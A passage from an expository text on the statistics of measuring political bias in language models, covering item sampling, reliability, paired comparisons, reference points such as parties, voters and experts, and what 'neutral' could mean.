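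The published test had room for 36 statements. There are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 from 50, and the researchers drew 500,000 of these selections at random. For each selection, they matched every respondent with the party whose answers were closest and calculated the share of respondents matched with each party. The respondents, their opinions and the parties' positions stayed the same, so any change in the shares came from the selection of statements.

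| Party or alliance | Vote in 2007 | Average share of advice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD&V–N-VA (Christian democrats) | 29.6% | 16.0% | 4.1 points |
| Vlaams Belang (extreme right) | 19.0% | 12.5% | 3.6 points |
| VLD-Vivant (liberals) | 18.8% | 6.8% | 3.9 points |
| SP.A-Spirit (socialists) | 16.3% | 39.2% | 7.2 points |
| Groen! (greens) | 6.3% | 3.8% | 2.5 points |

The Christian democrats received 5 percent of the advice with one selection of statements and 32 percent with another. The liberals' share ranged from 0.3 to 23 percent, and Vlaams Belang's from 4 to 26 percent. Weighting the statements by how much attention each party's manifesto gave to the issue raised the average standard deviation from 4.3 to 5.5 points.

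The ranges show the most extreme results of half a million draws, and a typical selection of statements changed the shares much less. The shares roughly followed a bell curve, so about 95 percent of selections gave the Christian democrats between 8 and 24 percent. The method also magnifies small changes, because each respondent counts only for the closest party, and a single statement can decide between two parties that are nearly tied. A mean score like Model A's would change more gradually.

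However, the simulation limits how different two selections can be, because any two sets of 36 drawn from the same 50 statements share at least 22. For a simple average, drawing 36 from 50 produces only about half the spread of drawing 36 from a very large pool. Walgrave and colleagues acknowledge that another list of 50 might have given different results, but they think a very different spread is unlikely because builders of such tools usually select statements by the same criteria.

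The socialists' average of 39 percent, more than twice their vote, also shows a limit of random sampling, although the two figures needn't match because people don't vote on issues alone. Averaging over half a million selections removed chance differences between them, but it couldn't remove a tendency built into the 50 statements. *A perfect match?* (2014), a later study of the same Belgian tool, found that the mix of statements systematically affected the results. With more left-right statements, the tool matched more left-wing voters with left-wing parties and more right-wing voters with right-wing ones, and parties with more extreme positions gained.

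Walgrave and colleagues also report that when a sample of people tried both StemWijzer and Kieskompas before the Dutch election of 2006, only 43 percent got the same advice from both. StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28 percent of them and the Christian Democrats to 13 percent. Kieskompas recommended the Socialist Party to 12 percent and the Christian Democrats to 21 percent. Walgrave and colleagues think the choice of statements is the most likely cause, though such tools can also differ in how they weight answers and match them with parties.

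### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose the tester puts the same eight items to a second invented model, Model B, also 200 times each.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gun control | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Carbon tax | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Abortion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Immigration | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| Police funding | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0.1 |
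| Tariffs | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Death penalty | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Score** | **−0.50** | **−0.30** | **0.20** |

With the items treated as a sample, Model B's interval runs from −0.69 to +0.09 and overlaps most of Model A's. If each model had answered a different set of eight items, the test couldn't tell the two apart, because the interval for the difference would run from about −0.31 to +0.71, which includes zero.

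But both models answered the same items. Police funding drew the most right-wing answers from both, so leaving it out would move both scores to the left and hardly change the gap between them. The eight differences range only from 0.1 to 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.093 and a standard error of 0.033. The interval for the average difference is 0.12 to 0.28, so Model B's answers are to the right of Model A's on issues of this kind, even though we don't know either model's position with much precision.

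The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two sets of item means correlate. In this example the correlation is 0.98. The gain is smaller in Miller's illustration, where two models have equally variable scores and a correlation of 0.5, and pairing halves the variance that comes from the choice of questions. The calculation needs the mean for every item, so a reader who has only the two totals and their intervals can't do it. This is another reason to publish all eight means.

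Pairing also makes it more useful to run each item many times. Run-to-run noise makes up about 1 percent of the variance in Model A's score but about three quarters of the variance in the difference, because pairing cancels most of the variation between items. With ten runs per item instead of 200, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.13, and a gap of 0.20 could easily be due to chance.

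Wang found the same pattern in a large set of tests with right and wrong answers, where noise from the runs was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect is about 11 percentage points. Pairing the problems and averaging many answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Political questions may behave differently, but the same calculation works for them.

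### What averaging does to measurement error

Survey researchers developed the case for long scales by studying voters. Suppose a respondent's answer to each item is x + e, where x is the respondent's general position and e is an error term for anything specific to that item, such as an unusual view on tariffs or a misread word. The average over K items is x plus the average of the K errors. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance Kσ², so their average has variance Kσ²/K² = σ²/K. An average over eight items therefore has an eighth of the error variance of a single item and about a third of its standard error.

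In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder used this rule to challenge the old finding that most Americans have no stable opinions on policy. That finding rested largely on single questions, which people often answered differently when asked again years later. The three political scientists averaged answers to many questions from the American National Election Studies within broad areas, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than the single answers. Their stability rose steadily with the number of questions and could approach that of party identification, one of the most stable attitudes in American politics. The averages also predicted presidential votes far better than single answers did.

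Error alone could make voters with stable opinions look as if they keep changing their minds. If half the variance in the answers to a question is error, answers from two interviews will correlate at only 0.5 even if no one's opinion has changed. Averaging ten such questions raises the correlation to 0.91.

The rule works only if the errors are independent. If the errors on any two items correlate at 0.1, perhaps because all the statements share a loaded style, averaging eight items leaves 21 percent of a single item's error variance instead of 12.5 percent. Adding more items would never bring that share below 10 percent.

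The Spearman–Brown formula expresses the same rule as a reliability, here the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between respondents. If the answers to any two items correlate at r across respondents, a scale of K items has a reliability of

K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r).

| Number of items | Reliability if r = 0.3 | Reliability if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
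| 8 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

When the average correlation between items (r) is 0.3, a tester needs 21 items to reach a reliability of 0.9. Each added item raises reliability by less than the one before, and 30 weakly correlated items are no more reliable than eight moderately correlated ones.

A reliability of 0.77 is compatible with an interval as wide as Model A's because the two measure different things. Reliability measures how well the scale tells respondents apart when they all answer the same items, so an item that pushes everyone to the left doesn't lower it. The interval reflects uncertainty in the level of one model's score, which such an item does shift.

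The correlation r depends on the respondents as well as the items. Voters range from far left to far right, so their answers to different items are correlated. If the models being compared all fall within a narrow range on the left, the real differences between them are small relative to the errors, and the same eight items will be less reliable. A tester therefore can't use r from a survey of people to calculate how reliably the scale ranks chatbots.

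### Cronbach's alpha needs a varied group

Cronbach's alpha is the usual way to estimate reliability from a single round of answers. For K items it is

α = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total),

where all the variances are across respondents. If people who answer one item on the left tend to answer the others on the left too, their totals spread out widely and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero.

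A single language model has no other respondents to compare it with, and repeated runs can't replace them. Model A answers each item in a separate conversation, so a chance right-wing answer on tariffs is unrelated to its answer on abortion in the same run. The expected alpha over its 200 runs is therefore zero, even though those runs are enough to estimate its average on these items to within 0.04.

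It is just as easy to get a misleadingly high alpha. When Models A and B are the only respondents and their item means are used as the answers, alpha is 0.97 because Model B is to the right of Model A on every item. Data from two models can't show how the items would relate across fifty models.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), humans and two language models rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent a person in a story was. Alpha was 0.92 for 199 humans and 0.88 for 210 runs of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o's ratings had less than a quarter of the humans' standard deviation. Alpha could not be calculated for 210 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet because 99.5 percent of them gave the lowest possible rating on all four qualities, so the undefined alpha reflects near-perfect consistency.

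Even a high alpha among many simulated respondents needs careful interpretation. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which used language models to simulate people's attitudes to retirement, points out that alpha can be high because answers to different items rise and fall together, as they would in a stereotype, while the simulated people vary less than real people do.

For related reasons, the 630 responses that Wachter and colleagues collected would be a poor basis for alpha. They came from only six models, four of which had been trained to be partisan. If that training had worked perfectly, the left-trained models would always have given the left-wing answer and the right-trained models the right-wing answer, and alpha for those four would be exactly 1 on any set of items. Alpha would then measure how thoroughly the training worked, even if another 10,000 runs were collected.

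Alpha would be worth reporting if it were calculated from a few dozen models from different developers, with runs averaged so that each model counts once. Even then, it would describe only how well the scale separates those models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, adds that a high alpha doesn't show that the items measure only one thing, or that they measure the intended thing.

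### Planning items, wordings and runs together

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, accounts for several sources of error at once. A small pilot study estimates how much variance each source contributes. The tester uses those estimates to calculate the expected error of larger designs and chooses the best one for the budget. The pilot needs repeated runs because, with only one reply per item, the tester can't distinguish a model's consistent quirk on that item from chance variation in its answers.

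For one model, a simple version of the formula is

variance of the score = I/K + V/W + J/(K × W) + E/(K × W × R),

with K items, W wordings of each and R runs of each wording. I is the variance between items, and E is the run-to-run variance. V covers shifts that a style of wording causes in all the items at once, and J covers the separate reactions of single items to their wording.

Model A's table used a single wording, so the variance of 0.23 between its items includes both I and J. Suppose the tester runs a pilot and estimates I at 0.18, J at 0.05 and V at 0.002, with E still at 0.55. The tester can collect up to 1,600 replies.

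| Items | Wordings | Runs | Standard error for issues of this kind | Standard error for these items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 200 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 1 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 5 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The last column leaves out I because choosing these items adds no error to a claim about only these items. For such a claim, using five wordings instead of one halves the error of the eight-item scale. For a claim about politics more broadly, adding wordings barely reduces the error, while adding items reduces it a great deal. All four designs use the same number of replies, and the one with 200 runs per item has the largest error in both columns.

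In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested this kind of planning on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, and wording for less than 3 percent. The planned design used its budget on new questions first, then on new wordings once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times in one wording, on the same budget, produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

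Differences between judges can cause more error than the choice of items. In Messing's safety test, language models judged whether replies were harmful. Differences between the judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 17 percent. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. A design with 120 times the cost cut it by only about another 5 percent. A political scale with free-text answers and an AI judge could have the same problem, and the formula would then need terms for the judge. Adding items wouldn't remove an error that one judge makes on all of them. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored such shared errors became less trustworthy as the number of items grew, because they kept narrowing while the shared error stayed the same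 size.

The way of asking can matter even more. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, studied what models say they prefer for themselves, such as avoiding shutdown or having free time. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes in five formats, with five repeats, and analyzed the five models with complete results. The coefficient was 0.35, where 1 would mean that a model's ranking of the outcomes stayed the same with new formats and new repeats. Doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

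Those formats differed from each other more than paraphrases of a political statement do. In one, for example, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it gave a rate at which it would trade one for the other. The figure of 38 therefore doesn't carry over to an issue scale. But formats that resembled each other gave similar results. Rankings from asking a model to choose and from asking it to predict its choice correlated at 0.99. A tester who adds five near-identical wordings may likewise see very stable scores without learning how much a real change of wording would move them.

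## What a raw score means when no population has taken the test

Model A's score of −0.50 means that the tester keyed three quarters of its answers (1,200 of 1,600) as left. No member of the public has answered these eight items, so the score isn't a percentile and doesn't show that Model A is to the left of three quarters of the public.

### Where the zero is

A respondent who gives equally many left and right answers scores zero, the middle of the scale, but the average adult could score almost anywhere on it. If polls on the individual items showed that, on average, 70 percent of adults give the left answer, the average adult would score −0.40. Model B, at −0.30, would then be slightly to the right of the average adult despite its negative score.

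A tester can change which stances score zero by making the proposals more or less extreme. Suppose the four left-wing proposals become a minimum wage of 40 dollars an hour, a ban on all handguns, a carbon tax that doubles the price of petrol, and legal abortion until birth. Model A agreed with the original four in 730 of 800 answers. If it agrees with the stronger versions in only 330 of 800, the mean of those items goes from −0.825 to +0.175. The four right-wing proposals are unchanged, so their mean is still −0.175. The total is now exactly zero, and Model A looks balanced although its stances haven't changed.

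Balanced keying doesn't prevent this, since each side still has four proposals. Screening for contested issues only limits it, because both mild and fairly extreme proposals can pass the 30 percent rule.

Random answers average zero, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model is centrist. *Navigating the digital spectrum* advises against reading scores near the middle of the Political Compass Test as real centrism, especially for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model.

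### Other models and earlier versions

Another model's score on the same items is the easiest reference point to get. The paired comparison of Models A and B showed, without a survey of people, that B answers questions on issues of this kind further to the right than A. But it doesn't show that B is moderate or conservative, because both models could be well to the left of the public, or to the right of it.

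Rankings of many models have the same limit and can also make small differences look large. Barmettler found that 19 leading models gave the same answer to the Swiss questionnaire 92.3 percent of the time on average, more often than politicians within a single party do. The most conservative of the 19 models could therefore differ from the rest on only a handful of questions.

A tester can also compare a model with its own earlier version. If an update moves Model A from −0.50 to −0.30 on the same items, its answers have moved to the right. Whether the update reduced the model's bias depends on where the public falls on the scale. If the average adult is at −0.40, Model A has gone from 0.10 left of the average to 0.10 right of it and is no closer than before.

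### Models that play partisans

Some testers make their own reference points by training one version of a model toward the left and another toward the right. Wachter and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, and both original models scored between their two trained versions.

If L is the score of the left-trained version and R the score of the right-trained one, a model with score S is at

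(S − L) / (R − L)

of the way from left to right. With L = −0.9 and R = +0.9, Model B's −0.30 is a third of the way. If the right-wing training had worked less well and R were only +0.3, Model B would be exactly halfway, and a report could call it balanced. Its own answers would be the same in both cases.

Wachter and colleagues describe the two original models as balanced overall, which goes beyond their evidence because a position between two partisans can be close to either of them. They acknowledge that their tool measures bias only relative to the chosen anchors, and the anchors don't appear to have been equally strong. The right-trained Llama still refused to take a side on 12.6 percent of the statements, compared with 3.5 percent for the left-trained one.

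Partisan models are more useful for checking the items. If the right-trained version doesn't give more right-wing answers to an item than the left-trained version, either the scoring key is wrong or the item has little to do with left and right.

Prompting a model to answer as a conservative or a progressive takes fewer resources than training it to, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* used such personas. But the personas may be caricatures. If a model's conservative persona is more extreme than most real conservatives, the model's ordinary answers will look closer to the middle than they are.

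### Party positions

Parties publish their positions, so a tester can compare a model with real political actors without running a survey. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, did this on a large scale before the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 97 policy proposals from three popular voting advice applications, plus 10 of their own, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a press release or a social media post.

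Every combination came in three forms. The neutral form only named the proposal, another told the model to present it as a good idea, and the third told the model to present it as a bad one. Six models each received 24,717 prompts, 148,302 in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the texts on a five-point scale from purely in favour (+2) to purely against (−2) and classified refusals separately. A model's position on a proposal was the average grade of its texts in the neutral form. The makers of the voting advice applications had already coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, using manifestos, experts and the parties' own answers.

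The table shows the average distance between three of the models and each party across the 97 proposals. The other three models had results much like Claude's.

| Party, from left to right | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT Chat Latest | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Green Party | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
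| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

The Social Democrats were nominally closest to all six models, but they were practically tied with the Moderates for Grok and with the Centre Party for GPT. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

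A press release from Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presented this as a more definite finding. In it, Bruinsma says that the models "often end up somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape". The paper supports less than that. Failing to find a significant difference between the parties doesn't show that the distances are equal, and Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a position near zero can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that cancel out.

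The distances are also hard to interpret because the coding gives no party a position of zero. A model that wrote balanced texts on every proposal would therefore be between 1 and 2 away from every party, depending only on how often the party answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree". It would be closest to the party that chose the milder answers most often, whatever that party's politics. Every distance in the study also falls between 1 and 2. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its small distance to the Social Democrats may partly reflect how firmly that party answers.

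The models also tended to write in favour of whatever the prompt named. Models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals come from opposite sides. No model wrote mostly negative texts about any proposal in the neutral form. One neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a text in favour. This tendency brings a model closer to parties that agree with many of the proposals. Grok's difference from the other models is more convincing, because it gave a conservative answer both times, opposing the third gender (−0.46) and strongly favouring the repeal (+1.92). Two people were to check a sample of Gemini's classifications by hand, but had not finished when the paper appeared.

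The party system also affects the result. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. A model that wrote the same texts in both countries could be placed near the middle among eight Swedish parties but on the left when compared with two American ones.

Parties' votes in parliament are an alternative to their questionnaire answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used them because quiz makers select their statements, while a parliament's agenda covers what legislators had to decide. The models it tested matched left and centre-left parties more closely than right-wing ones. But votes don't always reflect a party's views, since a party in a coalition sometimes votes for a compromise it dislikes.

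### Experts, and readers from both sides

Experts can judge a model's answers directly. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) and *NewsBench* (2026) describe a procedure for doing this, which is built from interviews with senior experts and so far covers only American politics. It sorts prompts into types, including factual questions, requests to argue a position, questions with loaded premises and questions about what should be done, and sets a standard for each. If a user asks for an argument for one side, writing it counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure. If a user asks what the government should do, the model has to present the positions fairly without steering the user.

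By this standard, neutrality is a property of a prompt and its reply together, and no single number can express it. This is a problem for any forced-choice scale. The items are about what should be done, and each of Model A's 1,600 answers favors a side. A model that gave four left answers and four right ones would score zero, but an expert following these rules would judge all eight replies to be steering.

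Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked ordinary people on each side of an issue instead. They define a neutral reply by two conditions. First, no other reply gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. Economists call the set of such replies the Pareto frontier. Second, among those replies, it has the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Without the first condition, a reply that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral.

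The study covered 20 issues on which American opinion is divided. It used a standard survey question on each issue to sort people into sides. Ten prompts per issue came from Reddit posts and ranged from strongly in favour to strongly against. Five models answered each prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote a reply for each side and a balanced reply with one paragraph per side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. There were 1,600 replies in total. Each of 7,434 participants rated four replies, on four different issues, without knowing which model had written them.

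| Reply | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |

These are averages on a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve), so 0.68 doesn't mean that 68 percent approved. The balanced reply came closest to the definition on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's usual replies had almost no gap between the sides, but they were on the frontier for only one issue, because both sides approved more of other replies. Balanced replies also lost more approval on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced reply was 26 points lower than their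 approval of a reply that took their side. One participant who disliked a balanced reply about school vouchers wrote that there weren't two sides to consider.

This method suits a tester without a population baseline especially well. It averages within each side, so the sample needs liberals and conservatives who are representative of their own side, but not in the right proportion. But it gives a side with 10 percent support as much weight as one with 90 percent, so the issues still need screening. People can also approve of a reply that is wrong. The method can't be used to interpret Model A's −0.50, because nobody can write a one-word answer to "Keep the death penalty" that both sides approve of. The tester would have to collect free-text replies to the eight items and show them to people.

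### The same models beside legislators, justices and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues show how much the choice of reference point matters by comparing largely the same 43 models with three groups of Americans. The models responded to the same bills, court cases or survey questions as each group, in that group's role.

For Congress, Aldahoul and colleagues used 1,221 floor votes by 1,327 members since 2007. They scaled the votes with a standard method that places people who vote alike near each other. The main axis separates the parties almost completely, and the models spread across nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans, so most models look moderate compared with legislators. Aldahoul and colleagues also conclude that the models are more liberal than most Democrats on a second axis, about civil rights. This conclusion needs checking, because they describe the upper end of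 that axis as conservative but place most models above the Republicans.

Forty language models ruled on 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. An item response model placed them on the same left-right scale as the justices, with Antonin Scalia fixed on the conservative side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side. Every model shown was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, the moderate conservatives, and a few were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson. In a simple count of agreements, though, most models agreed about as often with justices appointed by Democrats as with those appointed by Republicans, partly because the Court decides many cases unanimously.

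The comparison with voters used the 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study. On that scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 in 2022 and strong Republicans about +4.2. All the models had negative scores. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo and two others were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models, including two Claude models, were slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Counting each issue area separately, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

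So a journalist could use the same study to report that language models are moderate or that they resemble strong Democrats. Part of the contrast comes from the people the models are compared with. The parties in Congress have a wide gap between them, while voters are more mixed. But the questions and roles changed too, and the order of the models changed with them. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter, and Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern. If the three groups only provided different scales for measuring one fixed stance, the order would have stayed roughly the same.

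Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that this happens because a survey question about abortion makes its political direction obvious, while the description of a bill or a court case often doesn't. On the cases, the typical model matched the two parties' usual votes in a ratio of about 55 to 45, which is close to even. They describe the bills as about evenly split too, but their figure for bills corresponds to roughly 79 to 21. Models with moderate views and models that can't tell which side is which will both look moderate. Llama 3.2 1B, whose survey answers depended heavily on the order of the options, was among the most liberal models as both a legislator and a justice, which is another reason not to infer much from those positions.

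The voter comparison is more relevant to a short issue scale because both use the same kind of question. It also allows a stronger conclusion about training than comparing two versions of a model alone. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models.

| Model | Shift to the left after tuning, 2022 questions | Shift to the left after tuning, 2024 questions |
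|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base versions were mostly within a point of people who lean towards neither party, although Llama's was already at −1.73 on the 2022 questions. The tuned versions all ended near the strong Democrats. Without the survey, the tester would know only that tuning moved the answers to the left, not that they started near the middle of the electorate and ended near one edge.

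Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning creates the partisan pattern or greatly strengthens it. Three model families are a small sample, but all three moved in the same direction in both years. The base versions' central position is harder to interpret. Their answers were split almost evenly between liberal and conservative, so they could be near the centre because their stances cancel out. They may also have imitated an average American voter, as the prompt asked, in which case the tuned versions did this less well.

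Even with a very large survey, researchers must choose how to compare a model with people. Becchetti and Solferino (2025), in *Unveiling Biases in AI*, used about 350,000 responses to the European Social Survey, collected in more than 30 countries between 2002 and 2020. They asked ChatGPT 16 of the survey's questions, 30 times each, and also asked it to place itself on an 11-point left-right scale. It put itself at 4.65, a little left of the centre at 6. They calculated that people who answer as it does are at about 1.8, close to the far left.

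That figure is probably too extreme, because it comes from matching ChatGPT's answer to the *average* answer of each group on the left-right scale. Suppose half of the people on the far left and 40 percent of those in the centre give the strongest possible answer on protecting the environment. Both groups' averages are milder than that answer. If ChatGPT gives it every time, this method places ChatGPT at the far left or beyond, even though 40 percent of centrists gave the same answer. If we instead looked at where everyone who gave that answer stands, ChatGPT would land much closer to the centre, especially since a third of all respondents place themselves exactly there.

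Referendums show how a population answered single questions. Barmettler compared models' answers with the outcomes of 48 Swiss votes, and agreement with the majority ranged from 60.4 percent for Grok to 97.9 percent for GPT-5.4. But Grok answered no to 45 of the 48 proposals, whichever side they came from, so its figure mostly reflects how many proposals the Swiss rejected. A model may also have memorized the results of past referendums, which would inflate its agreement.

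### Whether any point is neutral

Even when a population baseline exists, calling its middle neutral needs a justification. Stray and colleagues point out that studies report a model's distance from the zero of a test, or from the distribution of public opinion, without explaining why either would be neutral. Becchetti and Solferino are an exception. They define "absolute bias" as distance from the centre and justify this by saying that the average European respondent stands there.

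The case for treating the median voter as neutral is democratic. Half the public is on either side, and no other position has a smaller total distance to everyone's views. The median also moves with public opinion, and each country has its own. That is a drawback as well, since the median American of 1958 opposed marriage between black and white people, and a chatbot that agreed would hardly have been neutral. A technical difficulty is that the middle of public opinion can have different scores depending on how it is defined. If 55 percent of adults favour the left answer to each of eight items, a model that always gives the majority answer scores −1.0, while the average adult scores −0.10.

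The midpoint between the parties has a different justification. Voters choose between parties, and if a model is equally far from both, neither can complain that it campaigns for the other. But a party can then shift the neutral point by becoming more extreme, and the midpoint may not be near the voters. On a scale where Aldahoul and colleagues set the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1, the median voter is near 0.30. A model at 0.40 would be to the right of the median voter and to the left of the midpoint, so each side could use the same data to accuse it of bias. With eight parties, as in Sweden, there is no single midpoint.

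Unlike either average, experts can separate disputes about values from disputes about facts. The procedure in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* counts it as a fault to present a weakly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one. A model halfway between two parties would have that fault whenever one party was wrong about the evidence. Expertise helps less with the death penalty, where people who agree on all the facts still disagree, and someone also has to choose the experts.

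Equal treatment is a standard that does not require finding a middle. A tester makes matching requests for the two sides and checks whether the model handles them alike, for example whether it writes equally good speeches for and against gun control. The federal guidance uses this idea when it suggests pairs of prompts. Bruinsma and colleagues have suitable data. Their models followed instructions to argue for a proposal 83 to 93 percent of the time and against one 97 to 99 percent of the time. Sorting the proposals into left and right would show whether either side gets less help. But a model can pass this test by refusing both requests, or by writing two equally good speeches and still giving the left answer whenever someone asks what it would do.

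Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that none of these can succeed completely, partly because a moderate view is itself a position. They also doubt that anyone could verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces a related argument to the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. He held that no institution can achieve all three, and gave up on neutral effects as impossible. The executive order of 2025 is mostly about neutral aims.

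Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. These include refusing, presenting all reasonable views, labelling a reply's bias, and giving every user the same answer. Each has a drawback. For example, refusing is safe but useless to the person who asked, and presenting every view can give the reader too much text.

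Degrees of neutrality still depend on a standard, and a model can become more neutral by one standard and less neutral by another. For example, a model that moves from 0.30 to 0.50 on the partisan scale moves from the median voter's position to the midpoint. For a short issue scale, it is sensible to name the reference point and give the distance from it, without using the word "neutral". The table does this for Model A and the other reference points, with invented results where the example has none.

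| Compared with | A sentence this can justify | A sentence it can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| The scale alone | "Three quarters of Model A's answers to these eight items were on the left." | "Model A is to the left of the public." |
| Another model | "Model A answers issues of this kind further left than Model B." | "Model B is a moderate." |
| An earlier version | "The update moved Model A's answers 0.20 to the right." | "The update made Model A less biased." |
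| Models trained as partisans | "Model A scores between its left-trained and right-trained versions." | "Model A is balanced." |
| Party positions | "Model A usually gives the Democratic answer on seven of these eight issues." | "Model A supports the Democrats." |
| Expert judgement | "Four of five experts thought this reply favoured the left." | "No reasonable person could call this reply fair." |
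| Approval from both sides | "Both sides approved of this reply about equally." | "This reply is accurate." |
| Legislators' votes | "Told to vote as a legislator, Model A votes between the two parties." | "Model A has the views of a moderate voter." |
| A representative survey | "Model A gave more left answers to these items than 80 percent of adults did." | "Model A would be neutral if it matched the median adult." |

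## Whether the total stands for one political stance

Suppose further training makes Model A oppose gun control as firmly as it used to support it, while its answers on the other seven issues stay the same. Its mean on the gun control item goes from −0.8 to +0.8, and its total moves from −0.50 to −0.30. Model B also scores −0.30, because it is slightly to the right of the original Model A on every item. The retrained Model A and Model B have the same total but will give users opposite answers about gun control.

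A single score can summarise a model's politics only if its answers are consistent across issues and random answers can be distinguished from moderate ones. Other tests of the same trait should give similar results, and the score should change when, and only when, the model's stance does.

### Whether the answers hang together

People's views on different political issues often don't go together. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most American voters have no belief system linking their views on different issues. Their answers to different policy questions correlated weakly, while those of candidates for Congress correlated much more strongly. Aldahoul and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that fewer than 20 percent of voters hold ideologically consistent views. Measurement error explains some of the inconsistency, since single answers are noisy,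 but many voters really do side with the left on some issues and with the right on others.

Such voters end up near the middle of a left-right scale, and political scientists disagree about what they are like. A voter with a total of zero may be a centrist who wants a slightly higher minimum wage and slightly tighter borders, or may want to double the minimum wage and deport everyone who is in the country illegally.

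Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, sorted people by their patterns of survey answers into three types: those whose views fit on a single liberal-conservative line, those who weren't paying attention, and those with genuine views that the line doesn't summarise. They concluded that most people who give mixed answers are real centrists. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, object that the method puts people on the line unless they answer at random or belong to one cluster with distinctive views. A voter with an individual mix of strong opinions does neither, so the method can misclassify them as a centrist. This problem was large in their simulations, and they consider it unproven that people who give mixed answers are mostly centrists. Aldahoul and colleagues read the reply as supporting the view that these people hold strong opinions that offset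 each other.

The same question arises for language models, so Aldahoul and colleagues also scored theirs issue by issue. Of the eight models they compare in detail, GPT-4o comes closest to a consistent partisan: nearly all its positions are close to the average strong Democrat's or further left. Mistral Large is liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Claude is the most conservative of the eight on abortion, and Gemini is the most conservative on climate.

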